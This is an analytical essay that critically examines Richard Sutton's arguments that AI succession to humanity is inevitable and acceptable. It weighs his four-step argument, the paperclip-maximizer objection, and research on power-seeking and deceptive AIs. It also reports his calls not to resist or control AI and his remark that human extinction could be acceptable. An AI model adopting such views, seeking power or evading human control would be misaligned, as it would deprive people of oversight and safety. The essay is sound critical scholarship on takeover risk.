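Richard Sutton has set out his view in slides, abstracts and keynote talks for more than ten years, so there is much less doubt about what he thinks than about what Larry Page thinks, which we know mostly from other people's memories. Sutton is a professor of computer science at the University of Alberta and won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argues that AI methods that exploit growing computing power end up beating methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. In July 2026 he left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to start his own lab (Constantin 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

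The successor Sutton has in mind is an agent that keeps learning from its own experience after people put it to work. He has called large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He admits that he can't yet show a large-scale example of the design he favours.

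### From "very probably" to "inevitable"

Sutton was more cautious at first. At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, he asked in *Creating Human-level AI* whether AI would inevitably happen if it was possible. He answered no, because we might destroy ourselves first. He thought that if we didn't, economic incentives would push towards human-level and then superhuman AI, and that probably nobody could forbid it, because it was too valuable and there were too many independent actors. He put the chance at "say 90%".

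He ended that talk by discussing sharing power, which he called the hard problem. He said that AIs would not all be under our control and that conventional humans would inevitably become less important. He advised his audience to lose their sense of entitlement and to include AIs in their circle of empathy.

Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* quotes a starker line from the same year. Sutton supposed that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, then asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life in the universe. The line is not in the Puerto Rico slides, so he either said it aloud there or used it in another talk. It is about extinction, so it doesn't directly show what he thinks of a worthless successor. But he describes AI killing everyone as what happens when everything fails, and his consolation is that intelligent life continues without us. A paperclip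 maximizer would be intelligent, so the consolation applies to it too, unless he means something more by "life".

In 2022 he described the goal of his field as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence, according to *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), published by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), which he advises. In July 2023, he gave a keynote in Shanghai titled "AI Succession". His advice not to resist succession comes from this talk, and *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes him as saying that we shouldn't fear it either. The paper calls him a "particularly egregious" example of a collaborator with AI, which criticizes his loyalties but doesn't address his argument.

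Sutton was more cheerful in his later talks. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that in his 2025 Edmonton keynote, which Amii published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), he claimed that humans have a cosmic role, which includes building machines clever enough to design things themselves. In June 2025, he told an audience at the National University of Singapore that AI was the inevitable next step in the development of the universe. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) adds that he expected the outcome to be an "unalloyed good".

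His estimates of when this will happen haven't become more confident to match. In 2015 he gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never arriving. *"经验时代"的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (Jin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he gave a 10% chance that people would understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030, and 50% by 2040. The forecasts are comparable because in 2015 he defined creating human-level AI as understanding intelligence well enough to design it. Even a 10% chance that human-level AI never arrives is inconsistent with calling succession inevitable.

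### The four steps

Sutton gave the argument its clearest form in September 2025, on the podcast of the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, it has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
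3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

Preventing one particular technology doesn't require a unified point of view, which humanity admittedly lacks. Governments that agreed on little else banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That comparison is only mildly encouraging, because manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals and superintelligence would be a far bigger prize. How hard a ban would be to enforce depends a good deal on whether Sutton is right about the technology. He told his MIT audience that the core of an AI might fit in "something like five pages of code", and Constantin describes his new lab as aiming for a system that learns on about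 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Inspectors couldn't reliably find such a system. But if powerful AI continues to need enormous data centres, a handful of governments could stop it even if they agreed on nothing else.

Sutton also *wants* humanity to stay uncoordinated on AI. In Singapore he urged his listeners to resist calls for centralised control, but they would have no need to resist it if it were impossible. The first step is therefore partly a fact about the world and partly a policy he supports, and people who disagree with the policy can work to make the step false.

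The claim that researchers will figure out intelligence may be right, but succession depends on it less than it seems to. Companies already build capable systems that nobody fully understands, and one of those could gain power before anyone develops a theory of intelligence. Succession would then happen without the feature Sutton most admires in it, our understanding of the minds that came after us.

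Of the four, the step from human-level intelligence to superintelligence is the easiest to accept. In his 2015 slides, Sutton pointed out that designers can use materials evolution never had, try things much faster, and make large jumps, while evolution has to proceed by small improvements. It would also be odd if the human brain were the best possible design. But his conclusion covers two very different outcomes. Augmented humans would probably keep consciousness and much of human culture, whereas a wholly artificial successor might have neither. Sutton tends to mention the two together, as in "create (or become)", which makes the conclusion sound safer than his argument shows it to be.

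The argument depends mostly on the remaining claim, which is about power. *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a conversation in which somebody defines intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across many domains. A friend points out that the most intelligent people alive would then be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By that definition, it is trivially true that the most intelligent things get their way, and we learn nothing about computers.

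Sutton has a partial reply, because he uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the *computational part* of the ability to achieve goals. An army or an inheritance helps you achieve goals but isn't computation. On this definition, the step is a real prediction that thinking well will eventually outweigh every other advantage. The evidence from human history is mixed. Humans dominate the planet largely because of their intelligence, but the best mathematicians have seldom held power over other people.

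*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the evolutionary record undermines the assumption that general intelligence is obviously valuable for survival. This is more relevant to how long an AI successor would last than to whether it would take over. An AI could take over and then destroy itself, leaving no successor.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives Sutton better support. The paper models a highly intelligent agent as one that acts optimally for its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes. Such agents "tend to" take an action, in the paper's sense, if it is optimal for most of the many reward functions considered. Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so having money increases it and being handcuffed reduces it. The paper gives a mathematical argument that optimal agents will tend to seek power in this sense. The argument concerns ideal agents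 rather than the systems that laboratories train, and the paper makes no claim about when AI might behave this way on a large scale. Seeking power also doesn't guarantee getting it, though very capable agents that seek it would presumably get quite a lot.

### Why the argument would work for paperclips

This mathematical result doesn't require the agents to want anything good. An agent that wants to cure diseases and an agent that wants paperclips both benefit from more money and fewer restraints.

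The same is true of Sutton's whole argument. If the first superintelligence were a paperclip maximizer, every step would still hold: humanity would be divided, researchers would have figured out intelligence and gone past the human level, and the most intelligent thing around would gain resources and power. The universe would then fill with paperclips. None of the steps is about goals, so if the argument works, it predicts this outcome as readily as it predicts a wise and happy civilisation of machines.

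Sutton's technical work makes it hard for him to reply that an intelligent agent would choose better goals. In reinforcement learning, as he explained to Patel, the right thing for an agent to do is whatever gets it reward. He told his MIT audience that he wants to design a mind that is general and "contains nothing specific to the world". In OaK, his proposed architecture, the agent sets itself new problems, but it does this in pursuit of reward. If the reward were for paperclips, an OaK agent would presumably set itself problems in metallurgy that helped it make more of them. This follows from the agent's design and is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

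The competition Sutton relies on might even favour worse successors. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* agrees that those who refuse to use powerful AIs will lose to those who do, but predicts that the winning AIs will tend to be deceptive and have weak moral constraints. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that companies in a hurry will be tempted to settle for an AI that is merely attractive enough to deploy, because one that is perfectly aligned with human goals is harder to make.

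It might be inevitable that *some* AI succeeds us without it being inevitable which one does. Somebody is bound to win the next election, but that doesn't mean the winner will be good or that voting is pointless. Asking why the smartest shouldn't be in power doesn't help the argument either, since they might want something terrible.

Sutton accepts part of this. Immediately after giving the four steps, he told Patel that the possible outcomes included good, less good and bad ones. This admission is important because it implies, as Page's optimism did, that an outcome could fall short of some standard. It is also hard to reconcile with the "unalloyed good" of three months earlier. But he didn't say what would make an outcome bad. He might have been thinking of an empty or pointless successor, in which case he is a conditional successionist. Or he might have been thinking only of a violent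 transition, in which case a worthless AI that took over peacefully wouldn't count as a bad outcome.

### Where the approval comes from

Sutton (2026) moves from prediction to approval in a single sentence of the abstract for *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in February 2026 at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. He writes that if we see AI as the universe's unavoidable next stage, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Inevitability might justify the courage, since people also need courage to face an incurable illness. But we don't expect them to be proud of the illness, so the pride and the sense of adventure need some other justification.

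Sutton's belief that succession is inevitable comes partly from his history of the universe. In the version he gave Patel, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. He calls this last change one of the four great stages of the universe, and he had already distinguished an Age of Replicators from an Age of Design in 2015. Replicators such as plants, animals and people can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. People, for example, can have intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designed things can be changed faster and in more ways because their makers understand them. Sutton says that AIs will eventually design other AIs, and that replication may stop mattering.

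This classification is quite appealing, but in 2015 Sutton defined the Age of Design as the period when designed things are most prominent. A universe full of paperclips fits that definition perfectly, because the paperclips, the factories and the machine that runs them are all designed. Coming later is also not a merit in itself, just as it wasn't for Page's next stage of evolution. Sutton invites us to take "the point of view of the universe", but, as Bernard Williams objected, the universe has no point of view.

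*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) finds a similar habit in earlier writing about AI. It argues that Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* avoids giving the cosmos a purpose only by treating technology as having its own inevitable fate. Sutton's stages are more open to this criticism because he attributes the direction to the universe itself. Guillaume Verdon appeals to physics in a similar way.

Perhaps Sutton values design for the understanding that comes with it. That would be a reason to want successors that understand things, but his own research methods raise a problem. In 2015 he contrasted designing an intelligence directly with what he called meta-design, in which people design only general principles and let computation and data determine the rest. He thinks meta-design wins in the long run, and "The Bitter Lesson" makes the same case. But a person who designs a learning algorithm may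 have little idea what it has learned, just as biologists understand natural selection very well and still can't explain most of what goes on in a crow's brain. If Sutton is right about how to build AI, our successors may be designed in a much weaker sense than his account of the universe requires.

He also wants us to feel pride in a scientific achievement, since people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and succeeding would be magnificent. But one can be proud of a discovery and appalled by its consequences. In his 2015 slides, Sutton lists the splitting of the atom among great discoveries and notes that it led to both atomic power and atomic bombs.

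Sutton also appeals to kinship. He told Patel that we can regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they are not us and be horrified, and that this feels to him like a choice. But if we can choose freely, our choice can't be evidence that the successor is any good, because we could make the same choice about a paperclip maximizer.

A talk from May 2023 is better evidence than the four steps of what would count as a good successor. fishpoint, in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, quotes Sutton in Korean translation as believing that AI will make the world more interesting, more plentiful, more dynamic, and more challenging in a good way. A paperclip universe would be plentiful, but it would be very uninteresting, and a world seems to be interesting only if someone in it can be interested. If this is what Sutton hopes for, his approval probably depends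 implicitly on the successor being conscious and doing a variety of things. The evidence is thin, since the words have passed through two languages and he was describing AI's benefits in general.

### Cooperation instead of control

Sutton's main practical proposal is that we should not try to control AIs, except for ordinary tools such as self-driving cars. He compares calls to pause AI, align it with people's goals or limit its computing power with attempts to control people through tariffs, sanctions and restrictions on speech. According to BetaKit, he finds the arguments for both kinds of control "eerily similar" and thinks fear drives both. He expects central authorities to abuse their power or obstruct everything. His alternative is decentralised cooperation, in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

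This account of how humans live together has a lot of merit. A baker and her customers can trade without sharing a goal in life, and nobody has to align them first. In Singapore, Sutton called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world", which overstates its importance, but not absurdly.

In 2015 he gave a second reason. He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if nobody forced them. He argued that slavery is both wrong and unstable, and warned that if we make superintelligent slaves, we will have superintelligent adversaries. His definition requires a will but not feelings, so a paperclip maximizer forced to work for us would count as a slave. If it has no experiences, it's doubtful that we would wrong it. The warning about adversaries applies even to an AI without experiences, but it doesn't show that freeing the AI would help,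 because a freed paperclip maximizer would still try to make paperclips from the iron in our blood.

So the proposal depends on AIs continuing to cooperate once they are free, and Sutton knows they might not. He said in Singapore that if AIs grow up in an environment where cooperation isn't rational, they won't cooperate. He would therefore change their environment rather than the AIs themselves. This is his best answer to people who worry about dangerous AIs, and it is more realistic than hoping AIs will be nice.

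But for an AI with goals unlike ours, cooperation is rational only while we can help or hinder it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines a version of this problem. When AI systems risk failure and humans prefer to restore the aligned ones, alignment acts as a kind of insurance for the AIs. The insurance loses its value as they come to depend less on human help, and a sufficiently autonomous population of AIs can keep expanding while humans decline. Like Sutton, the paper concludes that training alone won't keep AIs friendly and that incentives are needed. Unlike him, it calls for human institutions that retain influence over which AIs reproduce. It regards the replacement of humans as possible but not inevitable.

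Sutton's fourth step makes this problem worse. If the most intelligent things steadily gain resources and power, humans will have less and less to bargain with, and a machine that didn't care about us would eventually have no rational reason to cooperate. Sutton could avoid this by requiring that AIs value cooperation for its own sake, but someone would have to give them that goal, and he classes aligning AIs in that way as centralised control.

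Sutton's argument for inevitability gives him no reason to reject a paperclip maximizer, but his politics do. A single machine that turned the galaxy into factories would be the most centralised authority that ever existed, and anyone who dislikes a government committee on AI safety should find that intolerable. But his politics don't rule out a great many AIs trading peacefully with each other, even if none of them felt anything. Bostrom's uninhabited society is full of that kind of cooperation.

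### The response in Toronto

Sutton presented these ideas at the University of Toronto in June 2023, two weeks before the Shanghai keynote, in a session with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Gillian Hadfield, who directed the institute that hosted it. According to Rifat's summary in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He also argued that some AIs might one day be more like citizens than tools, and warned that if we kept AIs in an inferior position, they might eventually assert their place as our successors.

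Agüera y Arcas agreed with many of Sutton's points, including the difficulty of deciding who gets to choose an AI's values, but objected to thinking of intelligence in terms of dominance. He said people who fear that smarter beings will exterminate less smart ones forget that there are "virtually zero instances" of this in the historical record. Sutton agreed and said his thinking aimed to find approaches that avoid dominance.

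The historical claim is too strong. Early humans very likely helped wipe out many large mammals, and perhaps the Neanderthals, though it is unclear that the Neanderthals were any less intelligent. But if Agüera y Arcas was right that greater intelligence doesn't lead to dominance, Sutton's fourth step, that the most intelligent things inevitably end up with the power, would be doubtful. They could gain power without exterminating anybody, and this may be what Sutton had in mind. Humans would still depend on the goodwill of whatever held the power, which brings back the question of what it would want.

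Rifat also lists as a point of agreement that technological progress can look inevitable even though history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter. If Sutton agreed, he was giving up much of the case he was about to make in Shanghai. But Rifat is summarising a group discussion and doesn't say who agreed to what.

In Rifat's account, nobody on the panel asked Sutton about a successor with nothing of value in it. His public answers to people who fear AI have mostly been about their motives. In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that certain organisations and people who benefit from the fear were exaggerating and stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some of them may well be doing so, but a paperclip maximizer would be just as bad a successor whatever the motives of the people warning about it.

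## Richard Sutton under questioning

Sutton chooses which objections to answer in a talk, but he has less control in an interview. Between January 2024 and May 2026, Garrison Lovely, Daniel Faggella, Dwarkesh Patel, David Price and Sigal Samuel each published a piece based on an interview with him that covered succession. Patel in particular kept asking when Sutton's first answer didn't satisfy him.

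### What would outlast "meat humans"

The journalist Lovely spoke to Sutton for the January 2024 Jacobin article that also includes the line about everything failing. Sutton told him that biological extinction was "not the point". He said the light of humanity, our understanding, our intelligence and "our consciousness, if you will" could go on without "meat humans". Jacobin prints this remark right after Sutton's earlier lines about AI displacing us and leaves out the question that prompted it.

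If extinction isn't the point, as Sutton answered, then something else is, and we could lose that too. He couldn't have given this answer if he had expected everything that matters to disappear along with humans, so he was relying on something of ours surviving. In 2015 he relied on less, and his consolation was only that intelligent life of some kind would continue.

After mentioning understanding and intelligence, Sutton added consciousness with the words "if you will", which people use when they don't fully stand behind a term. He may have meant that consciousness was one more thing that would survive, in which case a paperclip maximizer with no experiences fails his test. Or he may have meant it as a grander name for understanding and intelligence, and a paperclip maximizer would have plenty of both.

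His later conversation with Patel slightly favours the second reading. He called intelligence the "essential part of humanness" and said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a small veneer. Most of what people would miss about humanity, such as its books and jokes, belongs to that veneer. But squirrels presumably feel things, so he can think people are mostly like squirrels without thinking that experience is dispensable.

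He also said *our* understanding, which an AI from another star wouldn't carry on. His own research weakens this consolation, because the agents he wants to build would learn from their own experience instead of from what humans have written. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an August 2026 interview with the two founders of his new lab, Javed says that such agents would meet human culture as part of their experience and should learn from it. They would then know our culture, but that doesn't mean they would carry it on, just as an anthropologist can know a religion thoroughly without practicing it. Even a paperclip maximizer would have reason to study us closely, at least while we could still interfere with it.

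### Faggella's interview

Faggella was the interviewer most likely to ask what would make a successor unworthy, since "worthy successor" is his own term. Sutton was the second guest in his podcast series of that name, in a 79-minute episode listed under 9 August 2024. According to Faggella's notes, the series is about "preferable and non-preferable futures", so its subject included bad successors. But the notes don't record whether he asked Sutton about one directly or how Sutton replied, and there seems to be no published transcript. The episode is therefore not evidence that Sutton either named or refused to name a condition that would make a successor unworthy.

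Faggella called the episode "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", presumably after something Sutton argued, and Sutton certainly argued something like it when he spoke to Patel a year later. If humanity never had control, succession can't take it away, but we could still lose everything else. A world that nobody controls can be full of people enjoying themselves or full of machines that feel nothing, and Sutton's point about control gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

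Four days after the interview, Liron Shapira released a reaction on his podcast, Doom Debates, titled *Richard Sutton Dismisses AI Extinction Fears with Simplistic Arguments* (2024). The episode notes describe Sutton as seeing AI as a positive force for progress rather than an extinction risk comparable to nuclear weapons. This is an opponent's summary, but it fits what Sutton has said elsewhere. It concerns how likely AI is to kill us, not what would make a world run by AIs worth having.

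### Nazis, Bolsheviks and the CEO of Intel

Patel's interview, published on 26 September 2025, is the best evidence of the five because anyone can read every question and reply about succession in order. Patel said he agreed with the four-step argument that succession is inevitable, but that succession could mean many different futures. He spent the rest of the conversation trying to find out which of them Sutton would mind.

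Sutton had suggested that we were free to think of AIs as our offspring. Patel answered that being human guarantees very little, since Nazis were human too, and we would be quite concerned about handing power to the next generation if we thought they would be Nazis. He also worried that AIs might gain a great deal of power very fast and that we don't fully understand them.

The Nazi example is a good one because it keeps the kinship Sutton appeals to and removes only the good values. Sutton didn't say whether he would mind Nazi successors. He replied that most people have little influence on what happens. They don't decide who controls the atom bombs, he said, and he often felt that even citizens don't control their nation states very much.

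That is true, but it doesn't answer the Nazi example. A German voter in 1932 had almost no influence over who took power but had every reason to care. Influence over AI is also more concentrated than influence over a large country. Most people have hardly any, but the people who design these systems, including Sutton, have a good deal.

He then said that a lot depends on how people feel about the present. Those who think things are going well will be suspicious of change. He thought the current situation was "pretty bad", so he was open to change. He said humanity might be the best thing there has been, but its track record was not super good.

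Patel replied that there are different kinds of change, such as the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution. He said that a Russian who thought the tsar was governing badly would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it.

Patel is right. Someone with a bad knee can be open to surgery and still ask what the surgeon plans to do. Sutton's concession that humanity may be the best thing there has been strengthens Patel's point, because replacing humanity with something worthless would then be a terrible loss, even if humanity is far from perfect.

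Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he wanted us to recognise our limits and avoid feeling entitled because we were here first. He asked how much control a particular species on a particular planet should have over the future. He said we should work on our own lives and families, which are much more controllable than the universe. He found it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants, because other people want something different, which leads to conflict.

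There is something in this, and the Bolsheviks were a better example for Sutton than he seems to have noticed. They were people who insisted that the future go their way, and the result was a great deal of conflict. But like his dislike of central control, this objection to planners counts against a paperclip maximizer too. It implies a condition on successors: they have to leave others room to pursue goals of their own. (Building a superintelligence is also an odd way to confine oneself to local goals.)

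Patel tried again with an analogy to raising children. He said parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president and their daughter to become CEO of Intel, but they can reasonably teach their children good values so that they use any power they end up with decently. He suggested aiming for something similar with AI, and called the values he had in mind "prosocial".

Sutton questioned the word and asked whether there were universal values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said parents manage to educate their children anyway. For example, they teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harmful things, without having worked out what true morality is.

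Patel could have pressed Sutton further. Sutton had said a few minutes earlier that succession might have good or bad outcomes, without requiring everyone to agree on what counts as good or bad. People who disagree bitterly about the best future can still agree that some futures would be very bad. For example, Christians, Marxists and utilitarians would all object to a future that contained only paperclips.

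In the last minute and a half, Sutton conceded more. He restated Patel's idea as teaching general principles, as we do with children, and said that this was all good. This was surprising, because he classes aligning AIs with people's goals as centralised control. He then added a condition that Patel hadn't mentioned, that perhaps we should also want change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. He also said that children will still come up with values that seem strange to their grandparents. Patel then ended the interview, so nobody asked Sutton who would have to volunteer or what should happen if they refused.

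The clearest condition Sutton gives in these interviews is that the change be voluntary. It covers only how a successor arrives, so people would meet it by willingly handing over their world to machines that felt nothing.

### A danger Sutton had already described

Just before the conversation turned to succession, Sutton described a way an AI's mind could go wrong. An AI might send off a copy of itself to learn about something, such as Indonesia, and want to absorb everything the copy had learned when it returned. He warned that this could be dangerous because the new material might contain viruses or "hidden goals" that could take over the AI and destroy it. He expected this to become a big concern.

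This is a sensible worry, and it undermines any general indifference about who wins. In Sutton's story, an outside goal gets into a mind, prevails there, and ruins it. He didn't say that prevailing made it the right goal for that mind. A misaligned AI that took over our civilisation would be doing much the same thing on a larger scale. If Sutton thinks an AI has good reason to protect itself against takeover by foreign goals, it's hard to see why humans shouldn't protect themselves too.

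Sutton accepts a large part of what his critics fear, that a capable AI might end up with goals that neither it nor its makers chose. He described this as a cybersecurity problem, and Patel moved on to succession without connecting the two.

### What Mowshowitz made of it

Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the interview and was exasperated by most of it, particularly Sutton's claims that large language models aren't intelligent and don't have goals. He thought Sutton was using words in ways that matched neither their definitions nor ordinary usage. If Mowshowitz is right, Sutton may also mean something unusual by "our consciousness, if you will."

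He was gentler on succession. He took Sutton to be saying that AI-dominated futures can be good or bad, and that we should think carefully about which we are steering towards and choose deliberately. He readily agreed with that, but objected that we needn't accept AI dominance as the only option or assume that humans will never be able to coordinate.

This is a generous summary. Sutton did say that we should try to make the future good, but he spent longer explaining why we should limit our ambition to shape it. He also called steering kind of aggressive, which someone who wants humans to steer carefully would be unlikely to say.

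The objection is a good one. Sutton's belief that succession is inevitable lowers the standard for a successor, which then only has to be better than the other AIs we might get. If humans can coordinate to stop succession, a successor also has to be better than carrying on without one.

### "Holding the universe back"

Price's essay about "cheerful apocalyptics" appeared in the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, within weeks of Patel's interview. When the conversation turned to AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said it would be OK if we were really "holding the universe back".

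This is an alarming thing to accept, but the condition is harder to meet than it first seems. Humans are holding the universe back only if it could be better and they are preventing that. A paperclip maximizer might consider us an obstacle to a universe full of paperclips, but that wouldn't satisfy Sutton's condition unless such a universe really were better. Sutton's answer therefore relies on the successor bringing about something good, although he doesn't say what.

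It's also hard to see how we could hold the universe back. About eight billion of us live on one planet, and almost everything else is out of our reach. AIs that wanted to fill the galaxy with art or mathematics could do it without killing anybody. Taken strictly, Sutton's condition is so rarely met that his answer is close to a no.

The exception is worrying, however, because we could get in the way of AIs by refusing to build them or trying to switch them off. If that is what Sutton means by holding the universe back, his exception would justify removing people who resist succession. He didn't say this, and he may not have thought of it. But he has said that we should not resist, and somebody who takes both remarks seriously could easily reach that conclusion.

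It is also unclear who would judge whether humans were holding anything back. Sutton said "really", so it isn't enough for the AIs to think humans are doing so. But in the case Price raised, the AIs do the killing, so they would be judging their own case.

Sutton's answers also seem to conflict on whether change must be voluntary. He told Patel it was very important that change not be imposed on people, but in Price's essay he allowed that people could rightly be wiped out for the sake of a better universe. Perhaps he regards voluntariness as important but not required, or perhaps he hadn't compared the two answers.

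### "The winner should be whoever wins"

In her May 2026 Vox article, Samuel reports that when she presented Sutton with an analogy to race, he paused for nine seconds. He then turned to coexistence and told her, "The winner should be whoever wins."

Page's charge of speciesism relied on a comparison with racism, but that comparison can also be used against successionists. Suppose somebody said that one race was bound to displace another because it was more intelligent, and that the losing race should accept this with courage and pride. Nearly everyone would be appalled, and few would first ask whether the claim about intelligence was true. A successionist who is also appalled has to explain why the same reasoning is acceptable when machines displace humans.

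We shouldn't read too much into the pause. Nine seconds is a long time in conversation, but someone thinking hard about a difficult comparison should be slow to answer. Readers also can't tell whether he often pauses that long, because reporters don't usually time pauses.

Sutton said the winner "should be" whoever wins. Saying "is" would have made the sentence true by definition and committed him to nothing. If he meant that whatever comes out on top deserves to, the sentence covers every possible successor, including a paperclip maximizer that defeated us. This is the nearest he comes in any of these interviews to unconditional successionism, and unlike his replies to Lovely, Patel and Price, it contains no condition.

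But people also use words like these to mean something much more reasonable. A chess tournament organiser might say that the winner should be whoever wins, meaning that nobody should fix the games. She is talking about fairness and takes for granted a set of rules that everyone knows, so she would still disqualify a player who poisoned an opponent.

This second meaning is quite likely, given the preceding remark about coexistence. Even so, "winner" is an odd word, because a baker and her customers can coexist without either one winning. A winner implies losers, and an account of coexistence needs to include what happens to them.

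### Whether his view hardened

A reader could reasonably conclude from Sutton's four available answers that he has gradually dropped his conditions for AI succession and now has none. In January 2024, he required that something of humanity continue. In September 2025, he said that change should be voluntary. A few weeks later, he considered it enough to justify replacing humans that they were in the way of something better, and by May 2026 he held that whoever wins should win.

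One reason to doubt this story is that the interviews may not have taken place in the order they were published. Magazine and newspaper writers can hold an interview for months before publishing it, so he might well have talked to Price before he talked to Patel. He was also responding to a different point in each interview. Voluntariness came up in a discussion of how to raise children, and it would be strange if he had used the same words in a discussion of extermination.

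His older remarks don't suggest that his view hardened, either. He was already playing down human extinction in 2015 and telling people not to resist succession in 2023. If he is an unconditional successionist now, he probably was one then. On this reading, he would always have accepted whichever successor prevailed, and he stated conditions only out of politeness. That would explain why he passed over the Nazis, since someone who would accept any successor has no comfortable answer about them. It would also explain why, in a decade of talks about our successors, he has said far more about why they will come than about what they must be like.

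However, Sutton keeps volunteering standards that someone who would accept any winner would have no reason to mention. He told Patel that some outcomes are bad, told Price that the universe would have to be better off, and brought up voluntary change.

On a more charitable reading, Sutton has consistently defended competition among many parties who have agreed to live together. His Toronto session in June 2023 supports this reading. According to Rifat, he said there that AIs and people could collaborate peacefully without flawless alignment, just as humans do with each other. He again recommended decentralised cooperation in the abstract of his IPAM talk, three months before Samuel's article. If he had this in mind when he replied to Samuel, then the winner is whoever does best in a peaceful society, and anyone who tried to take over by force would be breaking the rules.

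The August 2026 interview gives this reading some technical support. Javed argued that the world is too big for any one system to learn everything in it. He said two of the largest systems couldn't even model each other, because they would be equally complex, so there would always have to be several systems. Sutton agreed that there would be many minds, though there might be a single design. He seems to imagine a population of AIs rather than one machine that runs everything.

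That is only partly reassuring. A government can rule people without modelling their thoughts, so the difficulty of knowing everything doesn't prevent domination. Many minds can also share one goal. Sutton told the same interviewers that people will probably copy a trained robot and let the copies keep learning. Copies of a paperclip maximizer would learn different things, but they could all use what they learned to make paperclips.

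Sutton's most recent comment on what would happen to humans comes from the same interview. Alfred Lin, one of the interviewers, asked what would happen if everything went right with the new lab. Sutton said they would have something like true intelligence, and that it was hard to imagine exactly what would follow. Lin suggested that humans would become irrelevant. "I don't think that's true at all," said Sutton, and Lin said he and his colleague didn't either. According to Sequoia Capital's transcript, Sutton then said the world would become more exciting and interesting for humans, and he thought only large language models might be at risk.

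The remark doesn't sound like a hardening of his view. It also resembles his 2023 hope for a more interesting world, though he now specifies that humans will be the ones who are interested. But Sequoia is an investment firm, and Sutton mentioned in the interview that he had talked to his hosts about investing that day, so he may have had a commercial reason not to say that AI would make them irrelevant. The remark also doesn't contradict his earlier statements outright, because he expected humans to become less important, and they could lose most of their importance without becoming irrelevant.

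The coexistence reading seems to fit the evidence best. It makes sense of his politics and the standards he keeps mentioning, and we need to assume only that he spoke loosely to Samuel. His answer about extermination fits this reading least well, because extermination rules out coexistence.

### Whether voluntary change can go with accepting any winner

In statements eight months apart, Sutton said that change should be voluntary and that the winner should be whoever wins. Even if he meant fair competition, these claims are compatible only if nobody can win by force, which requires somebody or something to stop the powerful from imposing themselves on the weak.

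In an election, courts and police enforce the rules. Sutton distrusts central authority, and the superintelligence he expects to end up in power could change the rules or ignore them. He would reply that cooperation can last without an enforcer, since people who cheat lose their trading partners. But the threat of losing partners protects humans only while they have something to offer.

Another difficulty is that if succession is inevitable, nobody can refuse it, and it's unclear what volunteering for it would mean. The philosopher John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with somebody he has been longing to see. He is glad to stay and would stay even if he could leave, so his staying is voluntary although he isn't free to leave. Sutton may similarly want humanity to welcome what it couldn't have prevented, which would fit his habit of urging people to think positively about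 succession. But then his condition would be met as soon as people felt cheerful about succession, and it would give no protection to anyone who didn't want it.

If people really could refuse, the condition would filter out successors that humans think worthless, because hardly anyone who understood what a paperclip maximizer was would hand the world over to one. But human judgement would then decide what comes next, and Sutton told Patel to be wary of feeling entitled to decide that.

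Consent can also fail without anyone being forced. Each of us might choose an AI doctor, then an AI manager and then an AI friend, for good reasons every time, and our great-grandchildren might find that humans no longer decided anything, even though nobody had agreed to that. Bostrom's uninhabited society could come about this way.

### The question his interviewers left out

Patel, Price and Samuel all pressed Sutton on hard cases, but none of them asked him about a successor that was unconscious or pointless. Price asked about extinction, which is a separate question. An analogy with race tests whether intelligence entitles one group to displace another, but people of every race are conscious. Patel's Nazis were also conscious, and were objectionable because of what they wanted and did. Even if Sutton had firmly told Patel that he would never accept Nazi successors, we still wouldn't know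 what he thinks of harmless machines that aren't conscious.

A better test would remove the features that let him change the subject. Suppose humans die out peacefully over several centuries because they choose to have fewer children, and they leave the world to AIs that trade with each other and never fight. The AIs are far more intelligent than we are and understand physics completely, but they have no experiences. Nobody is coerced, and no central authority is in charge. Would anything have gone wrong?

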